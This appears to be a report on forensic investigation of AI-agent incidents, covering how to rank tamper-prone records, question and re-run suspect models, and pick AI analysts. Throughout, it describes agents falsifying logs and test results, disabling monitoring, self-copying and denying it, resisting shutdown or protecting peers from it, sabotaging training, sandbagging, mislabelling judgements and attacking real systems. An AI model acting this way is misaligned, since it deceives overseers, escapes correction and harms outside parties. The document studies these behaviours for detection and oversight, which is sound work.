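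This rule also applies to AI agents. Some of the Hugging Face agents had tampered with the software that ran their commands, so an investigator who used the same software could have received a false answer. Copying an agent's machine from the outside is safer. For the same reason, the suspect model should not collect the evidence or decide which files to keep.

Investigators can also use the rule to rank records by whether the suspect could write to them. The ranking below, from most to least trustworthy, combines examples from the two incidents.

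| Record | Could the agents write to it? |
|---|---|
| AISI's network monitoring | AISI found no attempt by the agents to attack its systems |
| OpenAI's transcripts, recorded outside the container | Agents falsified some commands and results as they were recorded, but investigators found no edits to earlier entries |
| The main message board | Any agent could post under any name, and by 19 July agents had administrator rights over the system holding it |
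| Log files inside an agent's container | Yes, and agents often edited them |

An intact record can still be misleading. A chain of thought can be false even if nobody has altered it, because the suspect model wrote it, and an intact copy only shows what the model wrote at the time. In AISI's most serious case, someone publicly challenged the agent's code, and the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub, the site hosting the project, to look harmless. The edited page could mislead someone reading it later, but a transcript of the agent's actions should include the edits.

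A record's place in the ranking can also change over time. The message board was more trustworthy before agents became administrators. Logs held by another company would normally rank near the top, but the agents had broken into Hugging Face, so investigators cannot assume its logs from those days are reliable. The developer can alter or withhold records too. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the outside investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

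Even a highly ranked record is more convincing when another one supports it. *Forensic Readiness*, an older paper on preparing for computer investigations, recommends comparing several sources of data. It also estimates that a good lead, such as the time of an intrusion alarm, could halve an 80-hour search through a disk. The Tor alert gave AISI staff such a lead.

### Tracing messages to their authors

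The Hugging Face investigators used the message board to test whether their transcripts were complete. They randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. An AI analyst searched the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the agent that wrote each message. It found the exact commands that posted 93 of them. It attributed six more to agents in the set without finding the commands, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. It could not find an author for the remaining message.

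The natural estimate is that 1% of messages came from agents outside the set, but a sample of 100 could easily understate the true share. Call that share $p$. The chance that a random sample contains no such message is $(1-p)^{100}$, and the chance that it contains exactly one is $100p(1-p)^{99}$. As $p$ rises, a sample with at most one becomes less likely. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

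$$(1-p)^{100} + 100p(1-p)^{99} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 0.047, or 4.7%. The board held about 63,000 messages of this type, so up to roughly 3,000 could have come from agents whose transcripts the investigators never saw. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity. That is a reasonable best estimate, but the sample alone supports only a little over 95% at this level of confidence.

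The transcripts are less complete than this suggests, because some have gaps. In all, the analyst could not find the posting of seven of the 100 messages, and the same calculation then gives an upper bound of about 12.7%. The investigators estimate that they have a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

These figures assume that the analyst traced the messages correctly. A false match would make the set look more complete than it was. The investigators had told the analyst to keep trying when a search failed, which may have encouraged doubtful matches. The known errors, however, were missed matches. In an earlier round with about 285 transcripts, the investigators' search traced three of 15 messages about the attack, and a more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. Neither result rules out a dishonest analyst, but each of the 93 full matches points to a specific command, so a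 person could check them.

A sample drawn from the board would also miss any messages that agents deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but saw none of these attempts succeed. They also think agents had little reason to do so. But they had no transcripts from the days when agents held administrator rights over OpenAI's systems, which would have made deletion easier.

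One way to look for deletions is to search the board for messages that the transcripts record agents sending. The investigators built a database of messages from the transcripts, but they used it to classify messages by topic. It contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than the board. They attribute most of the excess to failed attempts to post and some to duplicates, so anyone using the database to find deletions would first have to filter out both.

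### Testing reconstructed times

Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to record how far a machine's clock has drifted, because a small error can change the apparent order of events. The Hugging Face investigators had a bigger problem because their transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming that each step took equally long.

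The investigators tested this method by hiding known times one at a time, estimating each from its neighbours and comparing the estimate with the known time. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly measured accuracy where estimating was easy. The worst error was about nine hours, and they expect some estimates to be wrong by hours where known times are sparse or near the start or end of a transcript.

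The test also compared the transcripts only with themselves, so it could have missed the error if an agent's computer had consistently reported the wrong time. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the agent had seen the time, and the times in the transcripts were accurate to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates, all accurate to within a few minutes. If these ten were a random sample, a calculation like the one for the messages would still allow about 26% of the estimated times to be off by more than that.

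Errors of a few minutes in the estimated times hardly affect the account of an attack that lasted days, but they can change which agent appears to have done something first. At least three agents appear to have falsified a result before the one that made the technique popular, and the investigators accept that inaccurate times could explain this. Their analysis also placed one case of tampering before the message board existed. They think the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event was not tampering.

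## Questioning and testing the suspect model

Once investigators have the records and a copy of the model that they can run, they can question and test the suspect model. It may deny what it did, or admit only what they can already prove. It may recognise a test and behave well until it ends, or do badly on purpose to look incapable of what happened. An honest model can produce similar results, because it may be unable to explain why it acted and a badly designed test can confuse it.

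### Interviews and confessions

To interview a model, investigators usually cut off the transcript of the incident at some point, add a question and let the model answer as if someone had interrupted its work. They can ask the same question hundreds of times, reword it or move it to an earlier point in the transcript. Unlike a human suspect, the model will not remember the previous interviews.

Apollo Research's *Demo Example* (2025) describes a result from tests that Apollo published in December 2024. OpenAI's o1 had instructions to maximise a company's research speed at all costs, and then found an email about plans to replace it. In some runs it turned off the monitoring of its actions and copied itself over its successor. When a user asked whether it had done these things, it denied them in most cases. The instructions pushed o1 towards extreme behaviour, and it completed the whole sequence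 in fewer than 1% of runs. The test still showed that a model can do something harmful and then deny it when asked.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's research blog, describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. The team wanted to train a model to remove some of its internal representations related to introspection. Gemini objected, and the project lead overruled it. Gemini then planted a file of zeros where the training program would load the team's data, so the training appeared to run normally but removed nothing. Its status report described the run as successful and did not mention the file.

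The project lead then asked whether the run had used the approved data, whether the report had left out any local changes, and whether the company could treat the run as the one it had reviewed. Gemini admitted that it had created the file and that the training had removed nothing. It later said that the questions had "left me no room to lie by omission".

Gemini's report had misled the team mainly by leaving things out, and after these questions it could have hidden the tampering only by stating something false. Investigators should therefore ask about specific facts and word their questions so that an evasive reply would not answer them. But they have to know what to ask. An AI auditor ran this simulation and probably wrote the project lead's questions with the tampering in view, whereas a real project lead might have had no reason to suspect anything. A model willing to lie outright, as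 o1 was, could also have given false answers. The confession also comes from a single transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example.

How much a model admits also depends on its training. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) studied models that had become harmful as a side effect of further training. The models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour, although the researchers had not shown them examples of that behaviour. When the researchers trained the models back towards good behaviour, the models' descriptions changed too. Nobody had trained these models to keep a secret. By contrast, for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess when asked directly.

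Investigators seldom know which of these groups their suspect resembles, so they can learn little from a denial. They can, however, test their questions on a model whose secret they know, such as one from *AuditBench*, and count how often the questions reveal it. If the questions rarely work on such models, a suspect's passing them is no reason to believe it.

### Tests that do not depend on sincerity

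Investigators can use the records to check many of a model's claims about what it did, but not its claims about why it did it. If the project lead had looked in the folder that Gemini used, she would have found the file of zeros whatever Gemini told her.

To study motive, investigators can resample by running the model many times from the same point in the transcript and counting how often it repeats the act. If it deletes a monitor in 90 of 100 runs, it has a stable tendency to do so in that situation. If it does so only once, the original deletion may have been a fluke, although even a rare act matters in a model that runs millions of times. Resampling can also locate the decision. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a binary search for long transcripts. Investigators restart the model from the halfway point and see whether it still heads for the harmful act. If it does, the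 cause probably lies in the first half, and if it doesn't, something in the second half mattered. They then repeat the test from the middle of that half.

Counterfactual re-runs can then test a specific motive. If the agent that deleted its monitor did so because the monitor slowed it down, it should leave a fast monitor alone. Such a re-run is simple to try but hard to do cleanly, and the same post warns of three ways it can go wrong:

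- **Incomplete changes.** Investigators speed up the monitor but leave a complaint about its slowness in the project notes, so the agent still has a reason to think it is slow.
- **Side effects.** They speed it up by making it record less, which also makes it less of a threat to an agent with something to hide.
- **Interactions.** The agent would delete the monitor either to save time or to avoid being watched. Removing one reason leaves the other, so each appears to have no effect until investigators remove both.

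Because nobody can look up a model's true motive, *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments, meaning experiments whose results could not all have come from the same flaw. For example, five re-runs with the same unrealistic email in the transcript are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Redwood Research has proposed a test for a suspect that is too careful to give itself away. Investigators would train a second model on the suspect's outputs and audit that model instead. The test could work if the second model picks up even part of the suspect's misalignment but not the ability to hide it every time, since one slip is enough to expose it. Investigators could improve their chances by choosing outputs that have nothing to do with evading audits, but the method could still fail if the second model also learns to hide evidence. They would also need a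 comparison, such as a model trained in the same way on outputs from a model they have no reason to suspect. Otherwise, they might blame the suspect for a fault that the training introduced.

### The lazy programmer

One case in *Model Incrimination* concerns a minor offence by Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises it, a user asks Kimi to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit a small file (save it to the project's history). The check looks for type errors, which occur when code uses one kind of data where it should use another. The library already contains many of these errors, so the check blocks the commit. Kimi can either fix the errors first or bypass the check, in violation of the user's instructions. It bypasses the check in 13% of runs.

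Kimi's chain of thought often includes remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggests laziness as a motive. It sometimes also includes arguments that Kimi's own approach is more proper than the user's. The investigators treated laziness as a hypothesis and worked out what else would have to be true if Kimi were lazy.

If Kimi wants to avoid the work, it should take the workaround less often when there is less work. The investigators varied the number of type errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly as the number went down. Kimi might instead have misunderstood the task and thought it was not supposed to fix the errors. If so, it should also have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation as someone else's problem, but it never did. Together, these results are good evidence that Kimi knew what the task required and avoided it because of the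 effort.

Whether this is misalignment depends on whether Kimi also knew that the user would disapprove. A model that knows this has a reason to hide what it did, so the investigators let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would reveal the workaround. Kimi might prefer narrow reviews for innocent reasons, such as speed, so the investigators compared the runs in which it had cheated with those in which it had fixed all the errors. If Kimi were trying to hide its cheating, it should have chosen the narrow review more often in the runs where it cheated, but it did not.

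This result fits several explanations. Kimi may have seen nothing wrong with the workaround, recognised the choice of review as a test, failed to understand which review would expose the workaround, or known that the user would disapprove but been unwilling to cover it up.

How much the result should count depends on how often the test would catch a model that did know. Suppose investigators start out thinking there is a 50% chance that Kimi knew. Let $s$ be the chance that the test would expose a model that knew, and assume that it never wrongly accuses one that did not. After a negative result, the probability that Kimi knew is

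$$\frac{0.5(1-s)}{0.5(1-s)+0.5} = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If the test catches 90% of such models, this probability falls to about 9%. If the test catches 30%, the probability falls only to about 41%, and the investigators have learned little. Nobody has measured $s$ for the review test. To estimate it, investigators could give the same choice to a model they had trained to take shortcuts and conceal them. When a prediction fails and there is no such control, the post recommends changing one's mind only slightly. It concludes that Kimi's laziness is real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, although the investigators could easily be wrong about the latter.

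### Innocent explanations and convenient excuses

Kimi's shortcuts never looked very sinister, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases, most of them more alarming, that turned out to have innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 received web search results containing planted, defamatory content about Anthropic, its developer, and then made up search results. Anthropic investigated this apparent deception and found that the model had mistaken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Anthropic had trained the model to ignore such attacks.

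In another case, models solving maths problems disabled their shutdown mechanism, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that this behaviour, which could have been self-preservation, came from confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first.

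Other explanations cover only part of the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a scenario in which it faced deletion. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18%. The instruction had clearly encouraged the blackmail, but it does not explain why the model still blackmailed people in almost a fifth of runs without it.

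These cases are only weak evidence about more capable models, because a competent schemer would look for plausible deniability. It might wait for an ambiguous instruction or a badly labelled file, and do nothing suspicious where its intent would be obvious. Confusion also becomes a more useful excuse as investigators accept it more often.

Clarifying an ambiguous instruction to see whether the behaviour stops is a common test for confusion, but it is weaker when the model may be scheming. A schemer would also stop, because it could no longer use the ambiguity as an excuse. To distinguish the two, investigators can leave the instruction ambiguous and vary what the model gains by misreading it. A confused model should misread the instruction about as often when the mistake hurts it as when it helps. If the mistakes nearly always favour the model, or become more common when nobody seems to be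 watching, confusion is a poor explanation.

The post recommends a similar approach when a single transcript isn't enough to explain a model's behaviour. Investigators would vary the difficulty of the task, the amount of oversight and the model's own interest in the outcome, and look for patterns across many runs. They could also vary who gets hurt. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles, and prompting does little to stop it, but it mostly stops when it plays against a human. This is less worrying than if it cheated people just as readily.

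### How Anthropic inferred motive in four incidents

Anthropic had to make this kind of judgement about its own models in 2026, after Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. As in ExploitGym, the models had to break into a target, here a fictional company's machines, and retrieve a flag. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

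Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It said they were closer to operational failures than to misconduct, because the models had regularly written that the internet around them was a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and added a fourth incident, which its original search had missed. The company accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

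For the new assessment, Anthropic's researchers read the models' chains of thought again, asked follow-up questions, ran the models from edited transcripts and used interpretability tools. They say they trust the chains of thought and the answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the July mistake came from taking a chain of thought at face value, and much of the evidence that corrected it came from comparing the models' statements with their behaviour when the researchers changed the situation.

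In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that all this was happening in a simulation.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the systems were real, the researchers showed each result it received during the incident, without context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly read only about 1% that way during the incident. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not seen the instruction about internet access, which Mythos 5 could reasonably give some weight. But in almost 1,900 actions, Mythos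 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even while searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

Shortly after the model settled on the upload, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers, when questioned, that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. The rate at which it acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When it conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down in 7%.

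If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it less likely to continue. The researchers restarted it just before it committed to the upload and added signs of a real network. With these signs, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without them. It gave up its original route only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

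A model that sincerely relied on the simulation should have become more hesitant as the evidence against it grew. Mythos 5 behaved more as if it needed an excuse, and it continued for as long as it had one. Habit may explain part of this. When the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and their interpretability tools gave only weak hints that its statements differed from what it represented internally.

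**Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target, and wrote openly that the company was real. The researchers therefore tested two changes separately. Without either change, the model acted against the company in about 69% of runs. The rate was 67% when they added a domain record showing an established business. It fell to 23% when they added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. The model's belief that it had permission seems to have mattered much more than whether the company was real.

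Opus 4.7's interviews are harder to interpret. The model initially claimed in 75% of answers that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. The model may have realised its mistake, or it may have agreed with what the question implied. The re-runs are better evidence because the researchers could see what the model did without asking it to judge itself.

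An internal research model broke into an outside company's system but stopped once it recognised a real company's name. When the researchers restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so its stopping is weaker evidence of good judgement than the transcript alone suggests. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, since $1-0.945^{10}\approx 0.43$. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. The researchers saw the same effect of habit in this model as in Mythos 5, so each decision to continue may make the next one more likely. If so, the attack could have gone on much longer.

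The researchers also changed this model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When they restarted it from a point shortly after its assigned target went down, it quit within four turns in every run. This suggests that it attacked other systems partly because it saw no acceptable way to stop. The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to quit eight times, but another configuration error prevented it. Anthropic has studied that incident in less depth.

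Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no sign that they had coordinated, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. This finding falls between a simple mistake and scheming, the two explanations that investigators usually start with. It was more than a simple mistake because Mythos 5 set aside evidence that it was able to recognise. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes similar behaviour in current models to something like subconscious drives, combined with motivated reasoning and made-up explanations, rather than to a coherent hidden goal. If that is right, the question of whether a model "knew" may not always have a yes-or-no answer, and investigators will learn more from finding out what makes the model stop.

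These findings warrant caution because Anthropic was investigating its own products, and its researchers relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check every classification by hand. The researchers are more confident in differences between conditions, such as 69% against 23%, than in any single rate, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient will usually distort both sides of a comparison. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

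Anthropic also looked for a cause in training, the part of METR's proposal that the Hugging Face agreement left out. It found no single root cause. But before releasing Mythos 5, it had dropped some training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The researchers later returned to a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a broader set of such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released one. This experiment re-ran part of the training with different exercises, rather than re-running the incident. The result supports Anthropic's chosen remedy but does not establish where the bias came from.

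### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic then built simulations of the incidents to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. A model that harms simulated people because it correctly recognises a simulation may never harm real ones, but Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning on the real internet. The researchers cannot tell from these runs how readily the newer models would mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

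Evaluation awareness made models behave better in OpenAI's experiments, but it can also make them behave worse. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes recognised which misaligned action a test was looking for and deliberately took it. Investigators therefore cannot assume that a suspect that misbehaves in a test would behave at least as badly in real use.

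Investigators also cannot solve the problem by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test. In the simulated AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation. Lynch and colleagues found that it tampered covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. With so few runs, the difference is far too small to be meaningful. Gemini may also have suspected a test in those eight runs without writing it down.

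Investigators can make a test more realistic by starting it from the transcript of the real incident, since everything the model reads before the test begins is genuine. But the transcript also contains the model's earlier misconduct, and the model may just continue the pattern. A simulation built from scratch avoids this problem but is easier for the model to recognise as a test. If both methods give the same result, the evidence is stronger than from either alone, because their main weaknesses are different.

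Underperformance matters most when investigators want to know what the suspect could have done, for example whether it could have erased its traces. A model that fails a test of this ability may lack it, may be holding back, or may have misunderstood the task. DeepSeek R1 often did badly on a maths test after reading documentation about what would happen if it scored too well, because it took the documentation as an instruction to underperform. Investigators can compare test results with what the suspect did during the incident. If the transcript shows it breaking into a well-defended server, but it repeatedly fails to break into an easier one in the laboratory, they should not accept the laboratory result as a measure of its ability.

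## Choosing AI analysts: weaker trusted models and stronger untrusted ones

The Hugging Face investigators built their AI analysts on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under suspicion. Investigators who have a choice must weigh how well a model can understand the evidence against how likely it is to misreport it. A *trusted model* is one that investigators have evidence they can rely on, often because it is too weak to scheme competently. An *untrusted model* is one that may be deliberately deceptive as far as investigators can tell, and it is usually more capable. A capable model under investigation may do work that only other capable models can follow, and those are usually untrusted.

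### Analysts that share the suspect's values

Lynch and colleagues tested whether models would knowingly mislabel a transcript to influence what happened next. In each of 18 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to do work that involved either causing AI systems distress or political surveillance. Other models had to judge whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the models had read in their prompt that the developer would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models.

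Five Claude models acting as judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls. The researchers then reversed the consequence, so that the "compliant" label would count against the refusals. On the same transcripts, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, and Mythos Preview's fell from 85.6% to 16.7%. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that Claude had refused, then chose the false label to protect the refusal, which is good evidence that they mislabelled the transcripts intentionally.

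Some of the errors came from a loose definition. Judges sometimes argued that Claude had complied with Anthropic's principles, even if it had not complied with the operator. When the researchers explicitly ruled out this interpretation, the Claude judges' error rates fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%, and several of these judges often refused to give a label. When the researchers instead kept the loose definition and added an option to decline, most Claude judges declined most of the time, but none gave the correct label, and Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong one in 26.7% of calls.

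When an AI analyst openly refuses a task, investigators lose its help but are not misled. They should therefore define their labels precisely, let the analyst decline, and avoid telling it what will happen to the model under investigation. This last precaution has limits because the analyst may guess the consequence. Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of calls when the prompt did not mention the consequence. In the cases the researchers inspected, however, judges did not cite the label's likely use as their reason.

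The judges from other developers had much lower error rates, between 1.1% and 14.4%. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly, so other models might be just as dishonest about values they hold strongly.

The effect also appeared when the analyst did more of the work. The researchers asked Petri, an AI agent that audits other models, to run a whole test, write a report and add a label. The label was wrong in all ten runs with Opus 4.6 as the auditor, in seven of ten with Sonnet 4.6, and in none with GPT-5.4. In one Opus 4.6 run, the report described the refusal accurately and only the label was false, so counting labels would have missed a problem that someone reading the report could have spotted.

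### Bias towards familiar work

Models also favour their own work when they have no obvious reason to. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. Neither the quality of the answers nor knowing who wrote them explained the difference.

Such results are easy to misread, because a strong judge's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores with separate reference judgements of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controlled for quality and still found that GPT and Claude judges tended to favour models from their own families. The effect is not universal, though, as Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*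 (2026), large Gemma and Llama judges scored smaller models from their own families 3.8% and 2.6% higher than other judges did, while a large Qwen judge's scores for its own family were 2.8% lower.

None of these studies shows intent. One explanation is that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, and their own text is especially so. Choosing another developer's model may not remove the bias because, according to research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges also favour models that function similarly to themselves.

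In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied judgements closer to those an investigation needs. They asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes. In one version, the model rated an action it had just taken in the same conversation. In the other, a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Models tended to rate actions more favourably when they had just taken them. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction.

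The bias also made it harder for models to distinguish good code from bad. Researchers often measure this ability with AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen good item a better score than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1. In the test of code correctness, AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

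Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias, and giving the model more time to reason did not reliably remove the bias. Khullar and colleagues think the bias probably has a different cause from deliberate collusion, although the result is similar. Investigators can avoid much of this bias by giving the transcript to the analyst as evidence in a new conversation. An interview that continues the suspect's transcript lacks this protection.

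Starting a new conversation does not stop an analyst from believing what it reads too readily, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face inquiry. The evidence for this credulity consists of examples and the investigators' impressions, and it suggests bias. A transcript might also draw a model into misconduct. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Kirk and colleagues in which models did not start sabotaging safety research on their own, but sometimes continued sabotage already under way in a record they were given. The risk is probably smaller for an analyst, which reads such a record as evidence and is not asked to continue it.

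### Protecting other AI systems

An AI analyst may also protect the suspect simply because it is another AI system. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on experiments by researchers at two University of California campuses, led by Dawn Song. The researchers asked seven models to evaluate another model or manage its files, when doing the job properly would lead to that model's shutdown. Without being told to, all seven tried to prevent the shutdown at significant rates, for example by raising the other model's scores above the shutdown threshold.

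Kahn reports the highest rates for tampering with systems, which goes further than writing a false report. When it had previously worked well with the other model, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials. Some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching but inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. An analyst might likewise answer accurately in a known-answer test because it thought people were watching.

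The models' private notes show that at least some of this was deliberate. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Its reason for protecting the partner is less clear. The researchers suggest it may have been playing a role, copying patterns from its training data, applying a rule against harm too broadly, or acting on a real preference.

Google DeepMind earlier found that models' attempts to avoid their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Without such wording, the risk fell to almost nothing. Song says that her prompts contained no such language, but the models could read about their relationship with the other model and what a low score would do to it. Investigators can leave such information out and ask an analyst what a command did without asking whether the suspect should stay in service. Claude Haiku 4.5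 openly refused to complete tasks that would shut its peer down, which is again less of a problem than a false report.

### False reports of their own work

Current models that deceive investigators may most often do so to make their work look finished. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun for the organisation's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs.

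These figures are not rates, because METR chose 18 of the incidents as the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations. It found another 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Companies may also have missed or withheld worse cases. METR sorted the incidents into broad tiers of severity and used Claude Opus 4.7 to place each one within its tier. Seven of the incidents came from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7, so METR was partly relying on the model to judge its own conduct, though the tiers limit how much a biased grader could change.

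METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. Wiblin (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model. He blames training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem.

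An analyst with the same habit might read half of a long log and claim to have read it all. If it knew the claim was false, it would be sabotaging the inquiry, even if it had no interest in protecting the suspect. The claim would also tend to help the suspect, because nobody would have looked for misconduct in the unread half.

A model may also put less effort into safety work in particular. Shenoy and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks described as safety research than similar tasks with another purpose. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the model stated it meant to withhold help. Those stated intentions are evidence of deliberate underperformance, but the remaining gap could have another cause.

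Investigators can test a candidate analyst for motives of this kind. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company. The evaluators vary whether the research will change, improve or monitor that model or a different one. Before an inquiry, investigators could similarly give an analyst the same log twice, saying once that it came from the analyst's own model and once that it came from another developer's model.

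### Why error is the larger problem for now

Most evidence for deliberate deception comes from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke it, whereas ordinary failure is easy to find. Shenoy and colleagues had an expert researcher carry out ten new AI safety experiments honestly and produce 12 sabotaged versions, which contained 33 deliberate flaws in total. Auditors received the full record of one version and had to judge whether the researcher had sabotaged it and, if so, how.

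The 25 human auditors, who had AI help and 90 minutes for each record, scored an AUROC of 0.59. The best AI auditor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 0.73 working alone. On average, the humans fully identified 17.4% of the flaws and Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8%, although the study was too small to be sure that Fable 5.1 was better. Nothing in the study suggests that Fable 5.1 missed flaws on purpose.

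A simple calculation shows how likely sabotage must be before a weaker analyst becomes the better choice. Suppose that a stronger analyst finds 31.8% of the flaws when it is honest and none when it is not. A weaker analyst is always honest but finds only 17.4%, the human rate. If $q$ is the chance that the stronger analyst sabotages the inquiry, it finds $0.318(1-q)$ of the flaws on average. The weaker analyst does better only if

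$$q > 1-\frac{0.174}{0.318}\approx 0.45$$

If investigators only want to find as many flaws as possible, they should prefer the stronger analyst unless they think it has nearly a 50% chance of sabotaging the inquiry. But the number of flaws found understates the danger of sabotage, because a saboteur can report trivial flaws and hide the one that matters. Investigators should treat error as the main problem with present models, but still avoid making a serious finding depend on one analyst's honesty.

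### Four possible analysts

The table compares the main choices. Its entries on cost reflect the fact that larger models usually cost more to run.

| Analyst | Competence | Independence from the suspect | Confidentiality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect model itself | Equal to the suspect's | Very low | The developer keeps the logs, but a copy of the suspect learns about the inquiry | High for a frontier model, plus the cost of isolating it |
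| A sibling from the same developer | Often close to the suspect's | Low if both learned the same values | The developer keeps the logs | High if it is about as capable |
| Another developer's strong model | Can equal the suspect's | Higher, but not complete | The logs go to a competitor, unless investigators can run the model themselves | High, plus the time needed to agree terms |
| A weaker trusted model | Lower, especially on complex work | Less able to deceive, but may share the suspect's biases | Investigators can often run it on their own machines | Low to run, but it may need more human checking |

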